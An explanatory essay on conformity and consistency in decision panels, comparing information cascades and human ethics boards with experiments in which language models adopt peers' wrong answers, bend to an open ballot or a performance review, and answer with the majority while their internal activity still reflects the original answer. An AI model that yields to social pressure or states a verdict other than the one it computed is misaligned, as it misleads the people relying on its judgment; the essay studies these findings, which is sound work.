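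One early vote can affect many later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some of 101,281 comments on a news website an artificial upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 percent more likely to upvote those comments than untouched ones, and their final ratings were 25 percent higher on average. Because the artificial upvotes were assigned at random, comment quality does not explain the difference. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect, since later readers tended to correct them.

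### How sensible members settle on a wrong verdict

Panel members can herd even when none of them is timid or careless, and one way this happens is what economists call an information cascade. Suppose the members speak in turn on a yes-or-no question. Each has a private impression that is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

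1. The first member votes for whatever her impression favours.
2. The second does the same. If his impression contradicts her vote, the evidence is balanced, and he goes with his own.
3. If the first two agree, the third has two impressions on one side and at most one on the other. He should follow them whatever he privately thinks.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have voted that way regardless, so the third vote tells her nothing. She is in the same position he was in, and she follows too, as does everyone after her.

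The first two members are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the next two members start afresh. Once one verdict leads by two votes, extra members add nothing, so the panel settles on the wrong verdict with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 percent.

| Members | Wrong verdicts, separate votes | Wrong verdicts, votes in turn |
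|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 9 | 10% | 16% |
| 25 | 2% | 16% |

Each follower does better individually by copying the first two votes, which are right 84 percent of the time when they agree, compared with 70 percent for a member's own impression. The panel loses accuracy because the followers' votes don't reflect their own impressions. An observer who sees nine members agree may think the case is clear, although only the first two votes contained any evidence.

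A cascade is also easy to break. If a late speaker is known to be right 90 percent of the time, the odds in favour of that speaker's impression are 9 to 1. Two agreeing votes from members who are right 70 percent of the time give odds of only (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the late speaker should follow their own impression even when both votes go the other way. Members could also prevent the cascade by describing their impressions. If a member says "I leaned toward acquittal until I heard the first two", the next speaker learns that member's own impression, which a vote of "guilty" alone would not reveal.

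Real jurors do not know one another's error rates, but the arithmetic still shows how much a verdict can depend on who speaks first. If 70 percent of potential members lean toward acquittal, and members treat one another's votes as evidence in this way, about 16 percent of large panels will convict.

### Speaking order among three models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran the fullest test of speaking order in moral judgment by models, reported in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded, the 1,000 stories that had most divided commenters out of 3,272 from the Reddit forum AITA in early 2025. The models assigned blame using the forum's four verdicts or asked for more information, and discussed each story until they agreed or had completed four rounds. The researchers instructed them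 to look for the correct verdict and not to change sides just to reach consensus.

In simultaneous discussion, all members answer before seeing the others. The researchers ran it with each pair of models.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

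The percentages in the last column are shares of all 1,000 stories, including those on which the pair never disagreed. When Gemini and GPT disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict in nearly nine out of ten discussions, and GPT in about one in eighty. Any consensus they reached was therefore almost always GPT's original verdict. GPT had initially cleared the storyteller in 85 percent of cases and Gemini in 51 percent, so their discussions favoured the storyteller.

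In round-robin discussion, where each member sees the earlier answers before giving its own, GPT behaved quite differently. The two models agreed in the first round on nearly 90 percent of stories when Claude answered first, but on only about 40 percent when GPT did. They agreed on 66 percent without seeing each other's answers, so seeing GPT's verdict may sometimes have led Claude to disagree with it.

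In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's statistical model of these habits, each vote already cast for a verdict in the current round multiplied the odds that GPT would choose it by 9.2. If GPT would otherwise have chosen that verdict half the time, one earlier vote raises that to 90 percent. In the cascade example, a single 70-percent-reliable vote justifies multiplying the odds by only 7/3, or about 2.3, so GPT gave earlier votes far more weight than that reliability warrants. Each earlier vote multiplied the odds by 5.2 for Gemini and by only 1.03 for Claude, which is practically no effect. In further experiments, having just seen a verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek-V3.2 would choose it.

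When all three models discussed a story together, they nearly always reached consensus, but the speaking order affected their verdict. When GPT spoke first and Claude spoke last, the panel cleared the storyteller in over 70 percent of cases. The panel no longer leaned toward clearing the storyteller when Claude spoke second.

The same model can thus conform less than any other member of one panel and more than any other member of another. This is probably because GPT tends to repeat its own earlier verdict. In a simultaneous discussion, it has already given a verdict before it sees anyone else's, but when it speaks second, it has not. Each experiment ran only once, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently.

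### Pressure, persuasion and second thoughts

A model may change its verdict during a discussion for reasons unrelated to the discussion. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o several thousand difficult multiple-choice questions and studied the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered these questions again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering on its own, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons.

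Reconsidering alone changed 37 percent of the answers. Of the answers that did not change, 29 percent switched to another copy's answer once the copy saw what the others had chosen, and about 15 percent switched only when the copy also saw reasons. The share of answers changed by reconsidering alone ranged from 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's revision rates therefore combine the influence of other models with an unknown number of changes that reconsidering alone would have caused.

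A bare answer is also evidence, as the cascade shows, and following it can be sensible. The difference between the second and third groups is therefore not simply that one yielded to pressure and the other was persuaded. In this experiment, copies that followed bare answers corrected 349 mistakes and made 295 new ones. Copies that moved only after reading reasons did no better, with 146 going from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong.

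The panel's majority vote was no more accurate after discussion than after private reconsideration. A majority vote on the first answers was right on 76.2 percent of all the questions. That share rose to 77.35 percent after private reconsideration and was the same after a full exchange of reasons, which used 57 percent more text.

A better test for normative conformity uses a question without a right answer and varies only the audience. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) placed six models in an imaginary meeting that had to choose between displaying a banana and an apple. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit, told it that several others at the meeting preferred the other, and described the ballot as either secret or open.

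Four of the six models, including GPT-4o, followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was open. An open ballot made no difference to GPT-5.1, but it conformed when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. The smallest model never conformed. Three of the six ran at a setting that makes output nearly repeatable, so the 120 repetitions in each condition are much weaker evidence than 120 different decisions would be. Giving way over fruit is also only a matter of politeness, so a model that does so might not give way over whether a patient may refuse treatment.

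A model has no career that a performance review could harm. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned normative conformity from human writing without the motive that produced it in people. If so, whether models conform in this way depends largely on what the prompt says about an audience, and developers can change a prompt much more easily than courts can change a juror's wish to be liked.

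Some models go along with a majority while their internal activity still reflects their original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain". Three scripted peers then insist on a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answers again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer 8 percent of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25 percent, Qwen3.6-27B 39 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 90 percent.

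Ni and Zou checked whether the equivalent of "Spain" was among the 100 words that the models' internal activity most strongly pointed to at the moment the models gave in. It appeared there more often than an unrelated word of the same kind, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 to 24 points in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, and only 3 points in Llama.

This resembles a juror who votes guilty while privately disagreeing, but the researchers rightly avoid calling it a belief. When they hid the model's first answer, traces of the middle step appeared in all four models that gave in. A model can evidently compute "Spain" from the question while answering "Rome", so the trace may show only that it understood the question. Moral cases seldom depend on one unstated word, so the method would not easily detect a model that judges the woman's actions reasonable without saying so.

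In the same test, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 89 percent of the time when it was hidden. GPT-4.1 showed a similar contrast between speaking simultaneously and speaking second, which suggests that a visible earlier answer can strongly anchor a model.

### Majorities, allies and outsiders

Soffer and colleagues came closest to repeating Asch's experiment with models. They tested twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine kinds of question, including a text version of Asch's lines. They showed each model seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. The figures below for people come from Asch, except those in the last two rows, which come from a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues. In that experiment, the majority belonged either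 to the participant's own group or to another.

| Wrong majority | People who followed | Models that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, no group named | 32% | 13.3% |
| One ally gives the right answer | 5.5% | 14.1% |
| Unanimous, from one's own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Unanimous, from another group | 8% | 7.6% |

The models conformed less than people did, but the tasks were very different: the people judged lines by eye, and the models answered science questions. The models conformed most on the questions they found hardest, so they may conform more often than the 13.3 percent average on a moral case that divides reasonable people.

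The larger difference, in the second row, is the effect of an ally. One ally kept most of Asch's participants from following the majority but made no difference to the average model. The four largest models resisted slightly better with an ally. Smaller ones mostly kept following the wrong answer until the allies nearly matched or outnumbered the majority, as if they were responding only to the number on each side. Adding seats makes an ally more likely, which helps a dissenting juror but would therefore help a dissenting model much less.

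Telling a model that it belonged to Group Blue and its peers to Group Green cut conformity to 4.2 percent, even though the groups were arbitrary. When the prompt described the majority as AI assistants like the model itself, conformity rose to 17.4 percent. It was 20 percent when the one dissenter who gave the right answer was a human. If a hospital adds one clinician to a panel of models, the clinician's objection, labelled as human, might strengthen the models' agreement with each other.

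Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to 6.7 percent and removed most of the group effects. This is encouraging because current leading models usually reason by default, but they still conform when several answers are defensible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models in October, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times to show how often it chose each word. The researchers then offered it a choice of words and told it that the other participants had all picked one it had chosen less often.

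If the model had sometimes used that word itself, one other participant raised the word's share of the choices by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the shift was 30 points for words the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero for words with a quite different meaning. Going from five participants to ten made little difference to any of these results.

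These models would probably ignore the crowd on anything as clear as Asch's lines. Moral verdicts are often more like a choice between near-synonyms, because a model that usually calls an act "careless" may sometimes call it "reckless". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that a few agents could move a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. Their experiment tested only single steps, but the discussion in which two copies talked each other up from a rating of 2 to 6 looked much like such a series.

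### Copies that have talked to each other

Researchers also should not count copies of a model as independent samples once the copies have talked to each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, November 2026) describes an experiment in which eight copies of a Qwen3 model spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a public budget. Each copy filled in a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after the discussion. Copies that talked changed their answers by about 0.18 points more per trait than copies that received the same briefing but talked to nobody. This difference was nearly the same for two different budgets.

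When copies of a model wrote alone for just as long, about three-quarters of the extra change still appeared, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Talking to others was therefore probably not the main cause. A long history of its own text seems to alter a model's answers whether or not anyone replies.

Eight copies of a model that share a conversation can drift together, so the whole conversation counts as one observation. A developer who runs ten discussions with eight copies each has ten observations, and treating them as 80 would make the findings look much more certain than they are.

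### Private votes, hidden names and simultaneous answers

A private first vote is the human remedy for herding that carries over best to panels of AI models. Each model judges the case in a separate conversation whose prompt mentions no other members, and the software stores the verdict. This protects the vote from both kinds of conformity, because the model has no other members to follow or please. It does not remove errors that the models already share from training. Soffer and colleagues also recommend collecting private votes first and combining them before any discussion begins.

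An early vote can harm a jury's deliberation, so software running a panel of models can hide the count until every model has contributed its facts and arguments. It can also show each model its own first verdict during the discussion, which might have kept Qwen3.5-4B from giving in so often. But a model may then ignore opposing arguments. GPT-4.1 hardly ever revised a verdict it had already given, although its opponents' arguments were probably good more often than that. Developers could test for this by planting a decisive fact in another member's argument and checking whether the model changes its verdict.

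Hiding identities is a weaker remedy. Neutral labels such as "Member 3" would stop a model from favouring its own family or discounting a human, and would remove unverified credentials. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, one sentence describing the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited raised conformity to 19.6 percent, from 13.3 percent with no label. But unlabelled majorities still had more influence than majorities from another group, so anonymity would make influence more even without removing it. It also would not stop a cascade, because later members can follow earlier votes without knowing who cast them.

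Bito and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model its vote is secret could reduce conformity, but the promise would usually be false because developers read the votes. Not mentioning an audience in the prompt has much the same effect without deceiving the model.

When all the members answer at once, none has the advantage of speaking first, and software makes this easy to arrange. The protection lasts only one round, because everyone can then see the verdicts. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's discussions, Claude and Gemini then changed their verdicts in most of the cases where they had disagreed with another model. Asking each model to reconsider alone, as Hao and colleagues did, would show how many of those changes depended on discussion.

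Members of some panels have to speak in turn, for instance when each must answer the previous argument. The developer can then repeat the case with the members in different orders. Three members can speak in only six orders, so the developer of a small panel can try them all on an important case. If the verdict changes with the order, the panel should report a split and list the first votes.

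## Whether two panels would decide the same case alike

When the order of speakers changes a panel's verdict, a different panel could easily have reached a different one. Courts seldom learn how often this happens, because each real case normally goes to a single jury. Hospitals also rarely ask two ethics services about the same patient. Institutional review boards (IRBs) are easier to compare. A large medical trial runs at many hospitals under one written plan, called a protocol, and for decades each American hospital usually had its own board review it. Dozens of boards therefore judged the same protocol under the same federal rules.

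### One protocol, many boards

For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols to review boards at 32 major universities, and 22 boards took part. None of the protocols should have passed, because each raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form.

Most of the boards refused to approve the protocols as submitted, but their reasons differed. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, they objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but identified different deficiencies, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. That approval is compatible with the refusals if many boards rejected the protocols because of the form but accepted the design. A researcher could then have rewritten the form and exposed patients to a study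 that was unlikely to produce much useful knowledge.

The chair of one participating board objected that boards should not be judging scientific design. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have come from disagreement about what boards are for rather than from careless reading.

Differences between boards also affect how hospitals treat patients in real trials. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman and colleagues, 2001) compared 16 boards that had reviewed the same trial of two ways to ventilate patients with injured lungs. The last column of the table gives the chance that two of the 16 boards, picked at random, would differ, assuming that boards would have refused any practice they did not report allowing.

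| Practice | Boards that allowed it | Chance that two boards differ |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling patients without consent | 1 of 16 | 13% |
| Enrolling prisoners | 3 of 16 | 33% |
| Taking consent by telephone | 5 of 16 | 46% |

Federal regulations list the basic elements of informed consent. Only three of the 16 approved consent forms contained all of them, and two lacked four elements.

*Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol* (Stair et al., 2001) followed an asthma trial through 44 boards in 17 states. Eight boards approved it with little or no change, but the boards requested an average of 3.5 changes per site, 91 percent of them involving the consent form. All 44 eventually approved the basic protocol, including who could enrol and what treatment they would get, so a study that recorded only final decisions would have found perfect agreement.

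Many of the changes boards requested may have made little difference to patients. In a 1978 survey of 61 institutions, summarised by the National Academies, boards often modified consent forms, but the modified forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals.

Boards sometimes agree more than this. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, all 14 hospitals that sought approval for one study of how to improve care got it without revisions, 13 of them after conducting their own review. That kind of study probably gave the boards less to disagree about than a trial of treatments for critically ill patients, so a test made up of easy cases will make panels look consistent.

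Agreement within a board is also a poor guide to agreement between boards. One teaching hospital's board, studied in 1984, was unanimous in 97 percent of its decisions, but its members shared a chair, habits and past cases to go by. Unanimity among models that share a prompt is a similarly poor guide, because another developer's prompt might have produced a panel that unanimously reached the opposite decision.

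### What British committees noticed

As part of their oversight, British regulators run exercises called Shared Ethical Debates (ShEDs), in which several research ethics committees review the same application and analysts then compare the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe's *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* examines two ShEDs and a third exercise, of the "mystery shopper" type, which used a trial called WHEAT.

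The researchers listed the themes that each committee raised and identified each exercise's top themes. A committee's consistency score was the share of its themes that were top themes, so a committee that raised ten themes, including three top themes, scored 0.3. The average scores in the three exercises were 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32. Only one committee across the three exercises scored above 0.5.

The score somewhat penalizes thorough committees. If an exercise has four top themes, a committee that raises all four and twelve others scores 0.25, while a committee that raises one top theme and nothing else scores 1. A low average therefore shows that committees talked about different things, but not that they missed the important ones. Reporting the share of the top themes that each committee found would also help. That figure would be 100 percent for the first committee and 25 percent for the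 second.

British committees have become more consistent in their decisions, but the reasons they give in their minutes still vary widely. Goldman and Katz found much the same pattern.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Published reports of research ethics committees reaching opposite decisions on the same study are rarer than complaints about inconsistency suggest. *Differences between Research Ethics Committees* (Edwards, Stone and Swift, 2007) found 26 articles on discrepancies but only five reports in which some committees approved a study that others rejected.

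Agreement between boards is less reassuring than it sounds because boards reject very little. The teaching hospital's board reviewed 168 new protocols in a year and rejected none, though it deferred 13, four of which the researchers dropped. Two boards that approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads the protocols.

Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

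kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two boards each approve 90 of the same 100 protocols, and they agree on 90.

| | Board B approves | Board B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Board A approves | 85 | 5 |
| Board A rejects | 5 | 5 |

If the boards decided at random but kept their approval rates, both would approve with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Although the boards agree on 90 percent of protocols, board B approves half of those that board A rejects.

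If each board approved only half of the protocols and they still agreed on 90 percent, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80. So the same raw agreement can be mediocre or very good, depending on how often the boards approve. Kappa is undefined, however, when everybody gives the same answer to everything. For the 44 boards that all approved the asthma trial, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Publishing the full table of decisions is safer than publishing either figure alone.

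A high rate of agreement between model panels can be misleading when their verdicts lean heavily one way. Two panels that each clear 99 percent of the content they screen could agree on 98 percent of items without ever rejecting the same one.

### Faults and reasonable differences

People disagree about whether variation between ethics boards is defensible, except when it comes from lapses that nobody defends, such as tired members skipping a required part of the consent form.

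Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin (2004), in *Research Ethics Committees: Differences and Moral Judgement*, argue that inconsistency is bad when it comes from carelessness or conflicting interests, but acceptable when committees weigh moral considerations differently and there is no single answer for them all to find. McGuinness, in *Research ethics committees*, also denies that inconsistent outcomes are a sign of failure, and puts fair procedure first. Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the Decisions of Institutional Review Boards Be Consistent?*, describe a dilemma for anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions. Fixed rules give consistent answers but leave out morally relevant details, while using discretion to consider those details makes the answers less consistent. Friesen and colleagues favour discretion, with safeguards.

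Another defence of variation is that local boards know local conditions. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist, often heard this when he interviewed people who served on American boards. They said a local board knows the investigators and patients, can settle doubts in an informal chat, and feels responsible for its "own" subjects. But the differences he found seemed to reflect each institution's culture and history, and the personalities of its chairs and vocal members, more than the values of the surrounding community. Since many members say little at meetings, replacing one or two talkative people could change what a board decides.

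The ventilation trial contains both kinds of variation. Careful people can differ on whether to enrol prisoners, and the answer might reasonably depend on whether a hospital treats many of them. The 13 incomplete consent forms are much harder to defend as local judgment, because the required elements are the same across the country. A simple way to tell the two apart is to show a board what the other boards did and ask it to defend its decision. The board would probably correct an oversight at once but might stand by a considered judgment.

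All of this measures consistency, and two boards could agree on every case without protecting participants. Researchers mostly haven't measured protection. Abbott and Grady's systematic review of research on IRBs (2011) found no study of whether review actually protects the people who take part in research. The title of a 2023 report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office still calls for action to "examine effectiveness".

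### One board per study, or written precedents

The American government has dealt with variation between ethics boards mainly by having a single board review studies that run at several sites. Since January 2018, the National Institutes of Health has required this for most of the domestic multisite studies it funds, and the revised federal rules on human research contain a similar requirement.

Single review makes the decision uniform across hospitals but no more likely to be right. Suppose two-thirds of boards would approve a doubtful trial and one-third would refuse. Under local review the trial runs at about two-thirds of the hospitals, while under single review it runs everywhere or nowhere, depending on which board gets it. Single review avoids much duplicated work (boards took a median of 38 days to approve the asthma trial), but it also hides the disagreement that would have shown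 that the trial was doubtful. Klitzman's interviewees complained that central boards varied widely in quality.

Ethics boards could be required to follow precedent, as courts do. They already do so informally. Laura Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) describes board members who judge a new protocol by comparing it with ones their own board has handled before. These local precedents help explain why a board can be consistent with itself and still differ from another board, whose members remember other cases.

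Ethics boards could share written precedents. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021) piloted ways of summarising board decisions for future use. In Relias Media's *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*, Holly Fernandez Lynch, who co-chairs the group behind the pilot, says that boards often rely on institutional memory and that formal ways of looking back at old decisions "are rare".

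A precedent can start an information cascade, in which later boards follow earlier decisions instead of judging for themselves, so twenty consistent decisions may provide little more evidence than the first. A precedent with recorded reasons is safer, because a later board can check whether those reasons are sound and apply to the new case.

Developers could copy either remedy. Running one official panel for every user would be equivalent to single review and have the same drawback. Giving a panel its earlier decisions on similar cases would make it more consistent, but an early mistake would spread to later decisions unless somebody occasionally gave an old case to a panel that had not seen the precedent.

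### Rerunning a case on models

Comparing 44 boards took two postal surveys and many telephone calls, but a developer can put the same case to a model 44 times in minutes and change one detail at a time. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how often such changes altered the verdict, using 2,939 stories posted on the Reddit forum AITA in early 2025. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded. The models could blame the storyteller, the other side, everyone or nobody, or give no verdict.

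Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the stories. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all kept the core moral conflict. The researchers also varied the procedure while keeping the story the same. Normally, the model being tested received its instructions in the same message as the story and gave its verdict before explaining it.

| Change | Verdicts changed, all models | GPT-4.1 |
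|---|---|---|
| Minor detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Hint about who was to blame | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% | 21% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% | 39% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% | 47% |

For comparison, when the models judged each unaltered story three times, their verdicts varied on 8.3 percent of stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore treat the effect of minor details as noise. That is fair for the average model but less so for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts varied on only 3.9 percent.

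The hints sometimes pushed verdicts in an unexpected direction. One storyteller had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when the researchers changed only his closing question, replacing it with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". A human jury might also judge a man more harshly for sounding sure of himself, but the researchers did not give the rewritten stories to people, so nobody knows whether people's verdicts would have changed less.

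The strangest result is in the fifth row. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message where developers put standing instructions, changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's, even though it gave the models no new information about the story.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that procedure matters more than anything else they varied, but their design somewhat exaggerates the difference. They tested the effect of rewriting stories on the full collection, where more than half of the verdicts blamed the other side, the most stable verdict. They tested changes of procedure on 100 unaltered stories chosen to give equal numbers of the four main verdicts, so half of those stories started with a verdict of "everyone" or "nobody", the two least stable. A fair comparison would use the same 100 stories for both. The small sample also makes each model's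 figures uncertain by up to about 10 points, although that can't explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude.

Some of the 55 percent figure for models without instructions must be sorting error. Those models wrote free-form advice, which another model then sorted into verdicts, and two people who sorted 100 of the answers agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time. The direction of the change is clearer. Models blamed the storyteller alone in 38 percent of cases under the normal procedure and in 9 percent when they simply gave advice, mostly because they became supportive or declined to judge.

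Voting would correct only some of these changes. If three models agree on a yes-or-no verdict and a new procedure flips each model's verdict independently 22 percent of the time, the majority verdict flips 12 percent of the time. But most of the flips went in the same direction, and a majority vote can't correct a shift that a prompt causes in all the members. Across the three changes of procedure, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the storyteller to clearing them, and only 395 changed from clearing to blaming.

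### Exact repetition and shared reasons

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1 percent of the stories, the highest rate of the four models tested. But it was also the model most affected by where its instructions were placed.

Rerunning a case measures only the randomness in a model's output. Developers can lower this randomness by changing a setting, and the verdicts will then repeat almost perfectly whether they are right or wrong. Similarly, a board that approved every protocol would be perfectly consistent. In the formula for averages, rerunning a case measures the scatter, s, but not the shared bias, b.

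Reruns can still help identify close cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 stories 15 times each and scored the spread of verdicts with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they are evenly spread over the five options. A split of 14 to 1 scores about 0.15, and a split of 10 to 5 about 0.40. At a score of 0.05, rewriting the story had a 15 to 25 percent chance of changing the verdict, and at 0.4 the chance was 35 to 55 percent. If a panel's verdicts on a case differ between reruns, they are therefore likely to be sensitive to its wording too, and a developer could send the case to a person.

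Longer reasoning did not remove the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts overall in the sample used to test procedures. Verdicts matched across procedures 38 percent of the time for stories where the models always rechecked their conclusion in their written reasoning, compared with 76 percent for stories where they never did. The models tended to recheck the same stories, which suggests that those stories were hard, so rechecking probably didn't cause the instability.

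Comparing verdicts alone can also make two panels look more alike than they are. Suppose two panels both refuse a drug trial, one because the consent form hides a side effect and the other because half of the patients would go without a treatment they need. When the researcher rewrites the form and applies again, the first panel approves the trial and the second still refuses. The panels disagreed from the start about whether it was acceptable to withhold the treatment, but their first verdicts didn't show it.

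Committees often reach similar decisions for different reasons, whereas the models in Machidon and colleagues' study gave more similar reasons than human annotators did. Two panels of such models would look very consistent in both their decisions and their reasons even if they overlooked the same consideration, so someone still has to read and judge the reasons.

### Models as readers of research protocols

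Research ethics would be a natural place to compare human and model panels directly, since boards already have protocols that several committees have judged. Most published tests have given models easier tasks. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both long superseded, extract information from Japanese clinical research documents ten times. GPT-4o summarised the aims and background fully correctly in eight runs and GPT-4 in three. Both were right every time about the study's design and its risks and benefits. The models did not have to decide whether the study was ethical, and a single assessor marked the answers without a human board for comparison.

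The researchers describe both models as highly reproducible, but they measured how many runs at least partially matched the source document, not whether the ten answers matched one another. The comparison between prompts is more informative. With a customised prompt, GPT-4o listed exactly two benefits to participants in all ten runs. With a standard prompt, it listed between three and eight, including compensation for health risks and the protection of personal information. The customised prompt gave better answers here because it kept the model to benefits that the protocol described. But two hospitals with different customised prompts could each get a perfectly repeatable list that differs from the other's, much as two boards with different local precedents could reach different decisions.

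An older test, *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), came closer to real review by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for feedback on poor research protocols. GPT-4 did much better and often inferred bad practices that the text did not state. But some of the feedback praised a plan to add subjects after checking whether the result was statistically significant, a practice that makes false findings more likely. Both models gave better criticism when earlier prompts had evoked data ethics. Reviewing several protocols in one conversation might therefore change how a model treats the later ones, so each protocol should have its own conversation.

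Current proposals go further than these tests. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites work by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, who expect language models to make ethics review more consistent but want people to keep control of complex decisions. The paper also says models could check a board's new decisions against its past ones. This would give boards a formal way to look back at earlier decisions, which Fernandez Lynch says they lack.

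Researchers could use Goldman and Katz's design to test directly whether panels decide alike. They could plant known flaws in a few protocols and send them to human boards and to several model panels with different members and prompts. The flaws would serve as a partial answer key, which moral questions usually lack. Researchers could then compare how often each panel refused approval, which flaws it named, and whether two panels that both refused had noticed the same ones.

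## Advice, responsibility and the right to decide

Good judgment does not give a panel the authority to decide. A model panel that found every flaw planted in a research protocol would have shown that it can give good advice, but it would have no right to stop the study. An IRB has that right because federal rules grant it, and keeps it however much its decisions vary from those of other boards. Hospitals have tried both committees that advise and committees that decide, which makes the difference easy to see.

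In 1962 Seattle's Swedish Hospital set up a committee of laypeople that decided which patients would receive kidney dialysis, which was then very scarce. Clinical ethics consultation, which spread later, is mostly advisory, although a few American states have given hospital ethics committees legal authority over certain decisions.

The American Medical Association (AMA) gives consultants an advisory role, which protects patients as well as physicians. Neither has to accept a recommendation, and a patient or family may decline to take part at all. A 1997 AMA report says consultants should temper their recommendations when the patient and family did not take part in the discussion. This makes sense because the right treatment depends heavily on what the patient values. A competent adult may refuse a ventilator even if every consultant would recommend it and they have the better argument.

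The advice still has some influence, because the AMA asks physicians for their reasons only when they reject a recommendation, which makes following it easier. A hospital that used a model panel could remove this bias by asking physicians for a brief reason whether they follow the recommendation or reject it.

### One consultant, a small team or a full committee

In most of the American hospitals that Fox and colleagues surveyed, a small team usually handled ethics cases. The table compares their results with those of an earlier survey that Fox also led.

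| Who handles the case | Hospitals' usual method, 2000 | Hospitals' usual method, 2017–18 | Cases in hospitals with under 100 beds, 2017–18 | Cases in major teaching hospitals, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | 9% | 19% | 19% | 46% |
| Small team | 68% | 65% | 54% | 49% |
| Full committee | 23% | 16% | 27% | 5% |

The move toward single consultants probably has more to do with workload than with quality. Between the two surveys the estimated number of consultations nearly doubled, to 68,000 a year, while the number of people doing them fell from 29,000 to 27,000. The AMA's 1997 report acknowledged a lack of data on which arrangement worked best.

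A single ethics consultant can often reach the bedside quickly, and everyone knows who gave the advice, but nobody checks the consultant's personal values. A full committee can draw on medicine, law and religion, but it takes time to assemble, and a family may find it hard to tell who is responsible for its recommendation. Small teams are a compromise. Speed is a weaker reason to use a single model, since nine can read a file at the same time. The main arguments for using one are that it costs less and that the other eight may add few independent opinions.

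### How good the advice is

Ethics consultants often disagree about what to recommend. In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking published a survey in which people at a meeting of bioethics consultants gave advice on seven invented cases. Each patient was in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but showing no awareness. The cases differed in what the family wanted and in what the patient had written in an advance directive, a set of instructions about future care.

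The respondents broadly agreed on only one case, in which the directive and the family both favoured stopping life-prolonging treatment. There, 93 percent recommended stopping all of it. None of the respondents followed the directive in every case, and their advice depended partly on whether they would want such treatment themselves.

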